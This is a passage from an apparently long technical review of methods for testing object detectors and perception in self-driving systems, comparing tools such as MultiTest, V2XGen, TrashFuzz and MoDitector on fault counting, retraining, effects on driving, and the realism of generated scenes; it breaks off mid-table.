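Gao and colleagues write that MultiTest detects "hundreds of diverse faults", but their tables count errors, and many errors can have the same cause. For this reason, *CAFD* (2026), a paper on finding faults in neural networks, calls comparing methods by failure rates "highly misleading". Two test sets with the same number of failures may expose different numbers of faults.

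Some kinds of failure can be far more common than others. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that generates tests for whole driving systems. The vehicle failed at least one check in 169 runs. Of these, 150 involved a red-light violation, 76 leaving the lane, 23 a collision and 10 getting stuck, with some runs counted in more than one group. A random sample of the failures would consist mostly of red-light violations, so the researchers oversampled the rarer kinds.

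Even these labels describe symptoms rather than causes. A vehicle may run a red light because it didn't detect the light or because it planned badly. When the researchers checked the 169 cases by hand, they disagreed with the recorded labels in 13 and were uncertain about 19.

Repetition could be a serious problem for V2XGen. The V2V4Real test set contains recordings of nine drives, and according to its replication package, V2XGen splits the data by sequence. If each sequence is one drive, the seeds come from only four or five drives. Suppose the system misses the same hidden car for five seconds of a recording with ten scans per second. That produces 50 errors, or 150 with three altered versions of each scan. All of them score high for the same reason, so V2XGen's ranking may keep most of them.

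MultiTest starts from 200 randomly chosen scenes, which should make its failures more varied, but the examples on its *research question* page fall into a few familiar groups. Detectors missed distant or partly hidden cars, mistook background for cars, and misplaced boxes around partly covered cars. The page shows selected examples, so it doesn't show how common each group is.

Researchers usually estimate the number of faults by clustering failures. *CAFD* uses a method that computes features of each failing input, reduces them to fewer dimensions and looks for dense groups. Earlier experiments with this method suggested that failures in the same group share a cause. *Dynasto* (2026), which tests driving software in simulation, first removes near-duplicates, treating two failures as the same if the distance between them is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using about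 100 hand-sorted scenarios. They then group the remaining failures by events such as braking, because two cut-ins at slightly different positions can look unrelated in the raw data.

When the inserted objects are cars, a tester could group failures by the missed car's distance, its heading, how much of it is hidden and whether it was inserted or original. Clustering by features of the whole image would work poorly because they mostly describe the street. An original car that the detector misses in several versions of one seed scene should count as one failure.

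There is some evidence on whether guidance makes failures less varied. In the study of language-model applications, the approach that was best at finding failures found less varied ones, and variants that rewarded diversity lost some of its advantage in finding them. In Sorokin and Friedl's free-text experiment, guided search found more varied failures than random generation, but that search rewarded diversity, which MultiTest and V2XGen do not.

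The best guide may also depend on the goal. Attaoui and Pastore found the hardest images using mirroring and the most varied ones using surprise adequacy. Retraining worked about equally well with images from either guide or with images found using the correct labels.

### Retraining on generated scenes

A fault in a neural network can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, so developers usually retrain the network on examples of the failure. Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes for each detector, added 200 of them to KITTI's training data and trained for 40 epochs (passes through the data). They then tested the detectors on the other 800 scenes. The table shows the average AP in 2D and 3D.

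| Training data | Average AP |
|---|---|
| Original, no retraining | 69.08 |
| With MetaOD scenes | 69.35 |
| With MetaOD and TauLiM scenes | 70.04 |
| With TauLiM scenes | 74.48 |
| With random MultiTest scenes | 84.07 |
| With guided MultiTest scenes | 86.17 |

Guided scenes raised AP by 17.1 points and random ones by 15.0, so 88% of the gain was possible without guidance. The test may also have favoured the guided scenes. The original detectors have only one score, which suggests that all versions were tested on the same 800 scenes, presumably guided ones.

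The small gain from MetaOD's scenes suggests that additional training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The detectors must have learned something from MultiTest's scenes, but it may have been how the cars look. The cars all come from the same library and renderer, so 200 scenes could be enough for the detectors to learn to recognize them by their missing shadows or solid windows.

The camera-only detector's results support this suspicion. Before retraining, it scored 90.23 on KITTI and 60.21 on the generated scenes. After retraining on guided scenes, it scored 94.86 on the generated scenes, higher than its earlier score on KITTI's real data, even though the generated scenes were supposed to be harder.

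Gao and colleagues do not report how the retrained detectors did on unmodified KITTI scenes. It is also unclear whether scenes made from the same seed ended up in both the training and the test data. If so, the detectors had already seen some of the streets in the test data.

### Retrained detectors on real scenes

Wang and Su trained a detector on 900 photographs of traffic, continued training it in three ways, and tested each version on 100 other photographs. Continuing with the same 900 photographs gave an mAP of 9.3. Adding 900 MetaOD images that had caused failures raised the score to 10.5, while adding 900 unfiltered MetaOD images lowered it to 8.6.

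This is the best result for failure-based selection among the three tools, since training on the unfiltered images made the detector worse. But the test set had only 100 photographs, and all three scores are very low on a scale of 100. The labels were also incomplete, because Wang and Su reused those of the original photographs and left the pasted objects unlabeled. Training therefore taught the detector to treat a pasted car as background. Wang and Su suggest that overfitting caused the harm from the unfiltered images. The missing labels may be a better explanation, although the images that had caused failures had the same flaw.

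Guo and colleagues ran the largest test on real data. They retrained all six systems for ten epochs on the scenes selected from one half of the test set and then ran them on the unmodified scenes of the other half. The table shows the average AP.

| Dataset | Before | CooTest's selection | Random selection | Guided selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | 61.6 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 70.0 |
| V2X-Real | 52.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.1 |

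After retraining on generated scenes, occlusion errors on the real scenes in V2V4Real fell from an average of 1,318 to 878 when the generated scenes were selected randomly, and to 640 when selection was guided.

It is less clear that the inserted and altered cars caused the improvement. Each generated scene is mostly a real recording from a part of the dataset that the systems had not trained on. Ten epochs of training on the unaltered recordings might have helped almost as much, but the experiment did not include that control.

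Guided and random selection draw on the same recordings, so the difference between them is better evidence of what guidance adds. Guided selection gained 8.5 points of AP on V2V4Real and 10.8 on V2X-Real, which is 2.35 points more than random selection on each dataset. Random selection therefore achieved 72% of the gain on V2V4Real and 78% on V2X-Real.

The advantage also varies between systems. On V2V4Real, the late-fusion system reached 68.4 with guided selection and 68.1 with random selection, and its long-range errors did not fall. V2X-ViT reached 73.4 with guided selection and 70.4 with random selection, but with a spread of about 3 points over only three repetitions. Guided scenes also contain more partly hidden objects, so part of their advantage may come from the larger number of labelled examples. A tester could check this by selecting random scenes with as many partly hidden objects.

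### Other evidence from training with inserted objects

Researchers who insert objects to enlarge training sets also test on real recordings. They place objects at random, by a fixed plan or with a model of realistic positions, rather than using a detector's failures as a guide. Their results still suggest which placements are worth adding.

Results differ on whether random positions help when objects are added to training data. *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) trained a model to predict where objects could plausibly appear in a street photograph. Adding objects in those places improved detectors on two datasets, while completely random placement did much worse. For 3D detection, *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection* (2025) found that random positions and headings worked better, possibly because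 they add variety.

The two results may be compatible, because the second method still inserts objects in a physically plausible way. Its random positions are probably closer to MultiTest's random poses on the road than to cars scattered anywhere in a photograph. That would fit the retraining results, in which random placement on the road produced most of the gain.

Training data can be useful even when it has visible flaws. *MonoPlace3D* (2025) used KITTI to learn where cars, pedestrians and cyclists tend to be, then copied objects into those places. The copied objects had artefacts but still improved 3D detection. Training on MultiTest's scenes may therefore also help with real ones, despite the imperfect rendering.

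In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), vehicles inserted far from the camera improved the retrained detector more than close ones did. The researchers suggest that close vehicles block the view of other objects, and that detectors need more training on distant ones. V2XGen's emphasis on distant objects may therefore work better for choosing training data than MultiTest's emphasis on nearby cars.

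## When a wrong detection changes how the vehicle drives

MetaOD, MultiTest and V2XGen test only the detector, so their results don't show whether a missed car would have led to a crash. In a typical driving system, the perception module passes its bounding boxes to a prediction module, which estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planning module then chooses a path, and a control module steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. Each of these later modules can compensate for a wrong detection or make its effects worse.

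### Brief and lasting errors

A car that the detector misses in one frame usually stays in the vehicle's plans, because driving systems track objects over time. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tracker in Autoware, an open-source driving system, drops an object only after the detector has missed it for more than a second. At ten scans per second, that is about ten misses in a row. A second sensor may also detect the car, and a planner that keeps a wide safety margin can tolerate small errors in a bounding box.

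Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how much error a whole system tolerates. They took 100 uneventful drives by Pylot, a research driving system, in the simulator CARLA. They then repeated the drives while randomly enlarging, shrinking or shifting each detected box. With changes of up to 10%, 3% of the drives failed. With changes of up to 20% and 50%, the figures were 4% and 19%. (The paper gives 6% for the middle level, but its three repetitions average 4%.)

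Errors that always point the same way don't cancel out from one frame to the next, as random errors partly can. Suppose a detector places a car 2 metres wide half a metre too far to the side in every frame. The IoU is 0.6, so a test with a threshold of 0.5 counts every detection as correct. If the planner leaves a gap of 40 centimetres, the vehicle hits the car. Wang and colleagues show a similar collision, in which Pylot turned left while its detector placed the other cars too far to the left. Pylot kept accelerating because the gap looked safe.

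Failing to detect an object becomes dangerous when the failure lasts long enough to delay braking. In simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, and the vehicle crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 100 km/h, the vehicle covers nearly 17 metres in that time. Stop-and-go traffic produced fewer collisions, but the vehicle came within a metre of another car in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

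Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared lasting errors with intermittent ones. They simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection where the vehicle has to find a gap between five other cars. In about half the runs, they altered the information the controller receives, for example by deleting a car, inventing one or delaying the data.

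At each probability setting, lasting and intermittent errors are present for the same share of the time on average. At 10%, a lasting error affects one run in ten from start to finish, while an intermittent error affects a tenth of the moments in every run. Lasting errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 and intermittent errors by 2.34, so concentrating the same amount of error in fewer runs seems more dangerous than spreading it across all of them.

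The comparison with unaltered runs is less reliable, because something besides the errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The average minimum distance to another car was 8.62 metres in the unaltered runs and 1.73 metres less in the runs where lasting errors could occur. Averaged over the five probability settings, only 18% of these runs contained an error. To account for the whole reduction, the runs with an error would have had to come 9.5 metres closer on average, which is impossible from 8.62 metres.

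The effect also depended on which car was deleted or invented. Such an error with the first car in the line multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.09, while one with the third car reduced them to about a quarter. An AP score would count these errors equally.

### Scoring a drive by its distance from a violation

*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) uses TrashFuzz to test Baidu's driving system, Apollo, in the LGSVL simulator. TrashFuzz scores how the vehicle drives instead of the detector's bounding boxes.

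The program stores each roadside object as four numbers, two for its position, one for its rotation and one for its type. One of the position numbers is the distance to the right, and a negative value puts the object on the left. The type number is the index of a 3D model in a list. The search can therefore change 28 numbers in a scene with seven objects. The test also includes the vehicle's start and destination.

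The score comes from traffic laws written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how values change over time. A speed limit becomes "always, speed < 100". To score a drive, the program calculates how far the vehicle was below the limit at each moment and takes the smallest value:

robustness = min over time of (100 − speed)

The robustness score is 10 if the vehicle's top speed is 90 km/h, 2 if it is 98, and −5 if it is 105. A score of zero or less counts as a violation, so the search minimizes the score.

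Other laws require something to happen at least once, and for these the program takes the largest value instead. Suppose a vehicle has to exceed 2 km/h at some point within 10 seconds of the light turning green. If it reaches only 0.5 km/h in that time, the robustness is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. When a law joins two conditions with "and", the program uses the lower of their scores. When it joins them with "or", the program uses the higher.

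Using only the lower score can hide progress toward breaking a law in another way. Suppose the speed has to stay between 10 and 100 km/h, and the vehicle drives at between 40 and 90. Its slowest speed is 30 above the minimum and its fastest is 10 below the maximum, so the combined score is 10. Reducing its slowest speed to 25 would halve the distance to the minimum, but the score would still be 10.

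TrashFuzz therefore splits each law into violation goals and scores them separately. Driving too slowly would be one goal and driving too fast another. The method comes from LawBreaker, an earlier tool that changes how other vehicles and pedestrians behave in order to make driving systems break traffic laws. The 24 Chinese laws that Sun and colleagues could test in the simulator give 82 goals.

The score does not measure near failures of perception. If Apollo's confidence that a light is red falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but Apollo still stops correctly, the score can stay the same. MultiTest's score has flat regions for the same reason.

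### Changing one object at a time

The search works in rounds:

1. Simulate a drive past the current arrangement of objects, which is random in the first round.
2. For each object, make a version of the scene in which only that object has changed, and simulate it. The change has to satisfy the placement rules.
3. If a drive reaches a new violation goal, save the scene and remove the goal from the list.
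4. For the remaining goals, calculate how much each change affected the score, and build the next scene from the change with the largest effect per unit.

The effect per unit of change is

G = (ρ − ρ′) / (E − E′)

where ρ and ρ′ are the robustness before and after the change, and E and E′ are the old and new values of the number that changed. Suppose the current score is 10. Moving a bin from 25 to 27 metres ahead lowers it to 7, so G is 3 / −2 = −1.5. Moving a bench from 40 to 40.5 metres lowers it to 8, so G is 2 / −0.5 = −4. The search continues from the bench, although moving the bin brought the vehicle closer to a violation.

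This is reasonable if the trend continues, since moving the bench another 2 metres would reach zero. But a detector's output can change abruptly when an object moves slightly, so a large effect over half a metre may not predict what happens over the next two metres.

The search picks a change without using the sign of G, so it may choose one that raised the score. It could then try the opposite direction, but the published algorithm doesn't specify how to build the next scene.

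Another difficulty is that turns and moves are measured in different units. A 90-degree turn that lowers the score by 9 has an effect of 0.1 per degree, while a 1-metre move that lowers it by 1 has an effect of 1 per metre. Without some scaling, the search will tend to select small moves over large turns. The effect of changing the object's type also depends on an arbitrary numbering. Replacing model 1 with model 2 counts as a change of 1, while replacing it with model 15 counts as a change of 14.

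With seven objects, each round takes eight drives, so 620 drives allow 77 full rounds, compared with 310 for one object. Adding objects gives the search more possibilities but fewer rounds to explore them.

### Fifteen laws and 82 goals

TrashFuzz made Apollo violate 15 of the 24 laws, including rules on traffic lights, lane changes and overtaking. LawBreaker had made it violate 14 of them. The additional law concerns giving way when turning.

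In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues compared their search with LawBreaker's genetic algorithm. Both methods changed only roadside objects, followed the same placement rules, and had 620 drives per run. The table shows how many of the 82 goals each method reached in four repetitions.

| Added objects | Genetic algorithm, average | Genetic algorithm, range | TrashFuzz, average | TrashFuzz, range |
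|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.25 | 9–14 | 13.25 | 11–17 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 10–14 | 13 | 10–15 |
| 3 | 12 | 9–14 | 15.75 | 14–17 |
| 4 | 15 | 13–17 | 15.5 | 14–17 |
| 5 | 14 | 13–16 | 18 | 15–21 |
| 6 | 16.25 | 13–22 | 18.5 | 16–21 |
| 7 | 18.25 | 15–23 | 19.75 | 17–22 |

With seven objects, TrashFuzz's lead of 1.5 goals is small compared with the variation between repetitions, and the genetic algorithm had the best single result, 23. Four repetitions are too few to tell which method is better at that setting. But TrashFuzz had the higher average in all seven rows, by 2.2 goals overall. If the methods were equally good, the chance of TrashFuzz leading in every row would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1%, so it is probably a little better.

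Without any added objects, Apollo reached an average of 7 goals, with a range of 5 to 9. More than a third of the 19.75 goals may therefore not depend on bins or benches. Some of the 15 laws may also have been broken without them, but Sun and colleagues do not list which laws Apollo broke on the empty roadside. They also don't state how many drives they ran for this baseline. If they ran far fewer than 620, the baseline would miss violations that happen only occasionally.

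The table supports one search method over another, but the experiments didn't compare either with placing objects at random under the same rules and simulating 620 drives. A single object raised the average from 7 to between 11 and 13, so having anything at the roadside may account for much of the increase.

The software is also old. Sun and colleagues presented the paper in May 2026, but they used Apollo 7.0 because it was the latest version that ran reliably with LGSVL, a simulator whose developer ended support in 2022. A newer version of Apollo might avoid some of these violations or have others. Researchers can still test Apollo in simulation, since *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) connects it to another simulator, SORA-SVL.

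### Is perception the cause?

Sun and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In some scenes, Apollo mistook a bin for a pedestrian or a bicycle and waited for it to move. It could also mistake two bins close together for one vehicle, or a bin beside a bench for a single unknown object. These mistakes lasted for several frames. In other scenes, objects along the route interfered with traffic light recognition. Apollo either detected a red or yellow light that wasn't there and stopped indefinitely, or detected a red light as green and drove through it. In most of the failures, the vehicle hesitated or didn't move at all.

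A smaller test with Autoware found similar confusions, such as a mailbox mistaken for a pedestrian and a fence mistaken for a vehicle. That test covered only the perception output, so it doesn't show whether Autoware would have broken a law.

Wrong labels in Apollo's output are good evidence that perception failed, but weaker evidence that this failure caused the violation. A planner might also stop the vehicle beside a correctly recognised bin because the bin is close to its path. Sun and colleagues reproduced each problem at least three times, which makes a random glitch unlikely but doesn't rule out a planning fault, since that would recur too.

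The paper describes the traffic-light failures as an overload, so the cause could be a lack of computing power rather than a mistake in recognising the light. Apollo and the simulator ran on separate machines, and the average delay in Apollo's modules stayed below 0.1 seconds. But the average could be this low even if a longer delay occurred just as the vehicle reached the light.

A direct test would be to repeat the drive with the bins still in place but give Apollo the correct objects and light colours. If the violation disappeared, that would show the perception error was necessary for it. Sun and colleagues do not report such a test.

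Researchers had already replaced single components in this way. Around 2021, they looked for crashes in which driver-assistance software combined its camera and radar readings badly. They reran each crash with a rule that always picked the more accurate sensor, and kept the crashes that no longer happened. They also synchronized the simulator and the driving software so that random communication delays could not explain the difference.

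Wang and colleagues apply the idea to all four modules. MoDitector attributes a collision to perception only if perception made an error in the last half second and no other module did. It evaluates each module against the information that module received, so if perception misplaces a car and the planner steers safely around the wrong position, the planner has made no error.

By this strict standard, few collisions are due to perception alone. Wang and colleagues ran two existing tools that search for collisions in general. Together the tools found 363 collisions, of which 15 (4%) came only from perception. MoDitector couldn't assign 237 (65%) to a single module.

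The rule for detecting perception errors has problems, though. The formula is

error = 1 − average of (IoU · (D − d) / D)

where D is the perception range and d is the object's distance. An error above 0.5 counts as a perception failure. If the range is 100 metres and the only car is 60 metres away, a perfect box gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which counts as a failure. The average also covers only detected objects, so missing a car completely may not raise the error at all.

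The repeated drives are therefore stronger evidence. When Wang and colleagues supplied the true boxes from the first perception error onwards, 89.2% of the collisions attributed to perception no longer happened. Immediate braking prevented 100% of those attributed to planning and control, but this is weak evidence that planning or control was at fault, because braking can prevent a collision whatever caused it.

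If the vehicle avoids the collision when the test is repeated with the true boxes, then better perception would have been enough to prevent it. Perception isn't necessarily the only cause, though, because a more careful planner might have avoided the same collision even with the wrong boxes.

### Correct boxes that arrive too late

Pham and colleagues found a failure that comparing bounding boxes would not reveal. A LiDAR scan with more objects generally takes longer to process, and a driving system drops scans it can't process in time. In their demonstration, Autoware had to travel 60 metres and change lanes, which it did in 30 seconds. When they added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, it stopped and never completed the lane change, even when the lane was clear.

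The detector was as accurate as before, but the share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. In Pham and colleagues' account of the failure, the tracker lost some vehicles because too many scans were missing. When a vehicle reappeared, the system treated it as new, so it had no past positions from which to predict the vehicle's path. The predictions were poor, so the planner kept recalculating the route, which took still more computing time.

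This is one example, and the added vehicles also made the lane change harder apart from the delay. Repeating the drive with the same vehicles on a faster computer would separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the traffic. The delay also depends on the detector. On recorded scenes, adding objects slowed the model used in Autoware by 11.5 milliseconds on average but did not slow the one used in Apollo.

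Driving systems that share data between vehicles have a similar problem. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) found that communication delays mainly caused missed objects, that errors in the vehicles' estimated positions mainly caused misplaced boxes, and that both led to more driving violations. The study used a regression to relate types of perception error to violations, which can show that they occur together but not that an error caused a violation in a particular drive.

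### Cost, relevance and diagnosis

Simulated drives are slow. MoDitector needed an average of 176 seconds per scenario, 98% of it for the simulation. At that speed, one run of 620 drives takes 30 hours. The comparison between TrashFuzz and the genetic algorithm used up to 34,720 drives, which would take about 71 days on one computer. That is probably why the comparison had only four repetitions.

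Apollo's LiDAR detector, by contrast, took an average of 116 milliseconds per scan in Pham and colleagues' measurements, so it could process about 1,500 scans in the time of one MoDitector scenario. The real gap is smaller because inserting an object into a recorded scan also takes time, and a simulated drive tests several hundred successive scans instead of one.

Recorded scenes also don't change in response to the vehicle's actions. If a false detection makes the vehicle brake, the next recorded frame still shows the view from further down the road, as if it hadn't braked. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a vehicle that plans again after each observation can make up for some errors, which tests on recordings don't show.

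Researchers have therefore looked for detector scores that reflect the effect on driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) measures how much a detector's mistakes would change the vehicle's plan, so an error about a distant car that the vehicle would never reach counts for less. When this score and standard ones differed on which scene was worse, people agreed with this score 79% of the time. The effort-based method instead estimates how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision after each error.

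Such scores depend on the planner or the assumptions behind them. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into a full driving system in CARLA and checked which scores predicted how well it drove. The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines AP with separate measures of errors such as position and heading, was a better predictor than AP alone. Schreier and colleagues also warn against relying only on planner-based scores.

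Faults are easier to diagnose when the search scores the detector rather than the driving. When MultiTest finds a car that the detector missed, the developer has the exact scene and the missing box, but when TrashFuzz finds a vehicle that won't move, the developer still has to search through a whole drive and several modules for the cause. A cautious planner can also prevent a detector fault from affecting the driving on one street, even though the same fault would cause a crash on another. A search that scores only the driving would discard the first scene.

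MoDitector combines both kinds of score:

score = (error of the target module − average error of the others) − smallest distance to another object

The search looks for high values, so it favours drives in which the chosen module performs badly, the others perform well and the vehicle nearly hits something. In three-hour runs on four driving situations, it found an average total of 55.3 collisions attributed to perception over three repetitions, compared with 7.7 for random generation.

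Some of that advantage comes from the way MoDitector changes its scenes, so Wang and colleagues also tested the score without the module's errors, leaving only distance to a collision. They did this only for the prediction module. With distance alone, MoDitector found 33.0 collisions, which was still more than the 23.3 found by random generation. Adding the module's errors more than doubled the number, to 75.3.

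MoDitector changes traffic and weather rather than inserting roadside objects, but TrashFuzz could use a similar score that adds the detector's error on the bins and traffic lights to the distance from a violation. This score would guide the search while Apollo is still obeying traffic laws, and each violation found would come with a record of the detector's errors.

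## Realism against failure finding

A search for detector errors favours anything that makes the detector fail, including mistakes in the test. If a renderer leaves a hole in a car's side and the detector misses the car, the scene scores as highly as one where it misses a perfectly rendered car.

### How selection concentrates rendering faults

Suppose a tool generates 10,000 scenes, and 100 of them have a rendering fault that makes the detector fail. A tester who picks 200 scenes at random gets about two faulty ones. If a search instead keeps the 200 highest-scoring scenes, and all 100 faulty ones are among them, half of the result is faulty.

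The share of faulty scenes among those the search keeps is

share = f · a / k

where f is the share of faulty scenes among all candidates, a is the chance that a faulty scene scores high enough to stay, and k is the share of candidates the search keeps.

| Faulty candidates (f) | Chance of staying (a) | Candidates kept (k) | Faulty scenes in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 50% |
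| 1% | 40% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% | 5% |

V2XGen keeps 15% of its scenes in the main experiment, which limits the effect of faults. MultiTest makes up to 15 tries per seed scene. If 1% of tries have a fault, about 14% of the seeds that use all 15 tries will have at least one faulty try (1 − 0.99¹⁵). If the fault raises the score, MultiTest keeps the inserted car permanently.

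Inspecting a few random scenes is a poor way to find such faults. If 0.1% of candidates are faulty, a tester who looks at 100 of them has a 90% chance of seeing no fault, yet faulty scenes could still make up 5% of the search's results. Woodlief and colleagues' findings fit this pattern, since false alarms were more common among the larger drops in accuracy for four of their five programs.

### Three ways to build realism into the search

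Let x be a generated scene, F(x) its fitness, R(x) its realism and U(x) its lack of realism. A tester can set the search one of these tasks:

- **Threshold:** maximise F(x), subject to R(x) ≥ r
- **Penalty:** maximise F(x) − λ · U(x)
- **Most probable failure:** maximise p(x), subject to the detector failing on x

Here r is the lowest acceptable realism, λ sets the size of the penalty for unrealism, and p(x) is the probability of encountering scene x in real traffic.

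A threshold requires a realism score for each scene. FID and FRD can't provide one because they compare whole sets of images or point clouds. Researchers who test image classifiers have instead used autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier rebuilds images well if they resemble that data and badly if they don't. The tester can set a limit on the rebuilding error so that, for example, the check rejects only 1% of real images.

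*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared two such automated checks with the judgement of 220 people, using five test generators and three classification tasks. The checks accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the people 78% of the time. They did worse on datasets with complex images, so they may be less reliable on street scenes.

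Riccio and Tonella call an image "valid" if a person who knows the subject can confidently label it, which differs from the word's meaning in placement rules. They point out that an altered picture of a dog can be recognisable as an animal and still look extremely unrealistic. A car without a shadow would also be valid by this definition.

Suppose a check classifies 78% of both the faulty and the good scenes correctly. Applied to all 10,000 scenes in the example, it lets 22 of the 100 faulty ones through. If these all reach the top 200, they make up 11% of the result instead of 50%. But the check also rejects 2,178 good scenes, and probably not at random. An overturned car is realistic but looks unlike most training data, so the check may discard the rare scenes the tester needs.

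In another check, Zarei and colleagues changed the car's colour or the season in their images of cars in generated surroundings, and the detector still failed. It also failed on frames of videos generated from the images, which they take as a sign that the failures are realistic for systems that process video. The video result is weak evidence, because the generator starts from an image the detector failed on and is meant to keep its appearance consistent, so it can preserve an artefact as well as a real difficulty. Some of their images contained uneven road markings or unnatural text and objects.

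A penalty makes more sense for realism than for placement rules, because realism is a matter of degree. But choosing λ is difficult. Suppose scene A has a fitness of 0.6 and an unrealism of 0.5, while scene B has 0.4 and 0.1.

| λ | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The ranking reverses at λ = 0.5, and the formula gives no basis for choosing a value above or below that. A tester could run the search with several values and have people inspect the best scenes from each. Even with a large λ, the penalty may be too small for MultiTest, because its fitness has no upper limit. Three cars missed at 20 metres contribute 1.2, which exceeds the maximum penalty if λ is 1 and U ranges from 0 to 1.

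### The most probable failure

The third task comes from safety validation, which tests aircraft and vehicle software in simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure is called falsification, and MetaOD, MultiTest, V2XGen and TrashFuzz all do this.

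The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings methods from several fields into one framework and treats both falsification and the estimation of failure probability as forms of failure analysis by sampling. According to the article *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developers can't eliminate every failure in a complex environment like traffic, so they also need to know which ones are most likely.

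Suppose a detector misses two cars, one parked at a slight angle to the kerb and the other standing sideways across two lanes. Both cars add the same amount to MultiTest's fitness because both are 20 metres away. If the angled car occurs in one in 500 street scenes and the sideways car in one in 200,000, a search for the most probable failure returns the angled car.

Such a search still needs guidance before it finds its first failure. A tester could score failing scenes by p(x) and all other scenes by a negative number that approaches zero as the detector comes closer to failing. Every failure then ranks above every success, and a graded score such as the margin in confidence or IoU can guide the search toward a failure.

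The result depends on p(x), which, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, can come from expert knowledge or real-world data. For inserted cars, p(x) must give how often a car of a given type appears in a given position and heading on a given kind of street. If a tester has no such data and treats every permitted pose as equally likely, all failures are equally probable and the search reduces to falsification.

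Recorded scenes give good estimates of how often common positions occur, but not rare ones. If a position never occurs in 1,000 independent scenes, its true frequency could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A rate that high would matter for a vehicle that passes thousands of parked cars a day. Frequencies are even harder to estimate for trash bins, because Sun and colleagues' rules define where a bin may stand but not how often one stands there.

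The most probable single failure may also belong to a rare kind of failure. Suppose the detector fails at one position with a probability of 0.2%, and at each of a separate group of 50 neighbouring positions with a probability of 0.05%. The search returns the single position, although the vehicle would encounter a failure from the group 12.5 times as often.

If p(x) describes only poses, it also does not account for rendering errors. A car in an ordinary parking space has a high probability even if the renderer has left a hole in its door. A search for the most probable failure would still need a realism check on the sensor data.

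### Realism after several edits

Each inserted car adds artificial content to a recorded scene. Gao and colleagues measured an FID of 62.53 for MultiTest's images with one inserted car and 86.89 with up to three. (A higher FID or FRD means less realistic data.)

Guo and colleagues studied this more systematically for point clouds. They took 50 random scenes from each of nine drives, made one, two or three random edits, and repeated the experiment five times. They compared V2XGen with a combination of single-vehicle tools, which used MultiTest's method for insertion and deleted a car by just removing its points. The table shows the average FRD.

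| Dataset and method | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real, V2XGen | 186.6 | 204.9 | 232.2 |
| V2V4Real, single-vehicle tools | 199.5 | 239.2 | 281.2 |
| V2X-Real, V2XGen | 24.7 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
| V2X-Real, single-vehicle tools | 52.5 | 65.5 | 79.8 |

V2XGen had the lower FRD in every comparison, but its lead on V2X-Real shrank from 53% with one edit to 18% with three. In a survey of 22 participants, more preferred V2XGen's point clouds to the other method's for each of the five kinds of edit. Like MultiTest's survey, this one doesn't show whether either method's point clouds look real.

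Each additional edit raised V2XGen's FRD by roughly 20 points on both datasets. Extending the trend back to zero edits gives about 5 for V2X-Real and about 160 for V2V4Real, so most of the distance on V2V4Real seems to have another cause. Small samples may contribute, since each set has only 50 seed scenes. Calculating FRD between two sets of unedited scans would show how much of the distance exists without any edits.

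The increase also varies widely between drives. On V2V4Real, going from one edit to three raised FRD from 202.8 to 211.3 in one drive and from 236.3 to 378.3 in another.

FRD can rise as cars are added even if the third looks as good as the first, because three cars change more of the scene than one. The chance that a scene contains a serious fault also rises with each edit. If each edit has a 1% chance of introducing one, about 3% of scenes with three edits have at least one.

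This matters for V2XGen's selection because its pool mixes scenes with one, two and three edits. More edits give the detector more chances to miss something, so the top 15% probably contains more three-edit scenes than a random 15% does. The selected scenes would then be less realistic than the pool as a whole, even if no edit had an obvious fault.

The published scores can't confirm this, because the scores that matter most are those of the scenes the search keeps. Guo and colleagues calculated FRD on random edits, before selecting any by fitness, and Gao and colleagues don't describe selecting scenes by fitness in their realism experiment.

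### Why realism and accuracy fall together

The negative rank correlation that Guo and colleagues found between FRD and AP was statistically significant for all six systems (p < 0.05). They see no evidence in it that unrealistic changes lowered accuracy, although such an effect would produce exactly this result. (A rank correlation runs from −1, when two rankings are in opposite order, to 1, when they are the same.)

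The number of edits could also produce it, by affecting both measures. Suppose rendering has no effect on the detector, but each edit lowers AP by 3 points because the new cars hide others. With V2X-Real's average FRD values, the results might be:

| Edits | FRD | AP |
|---|---|---|
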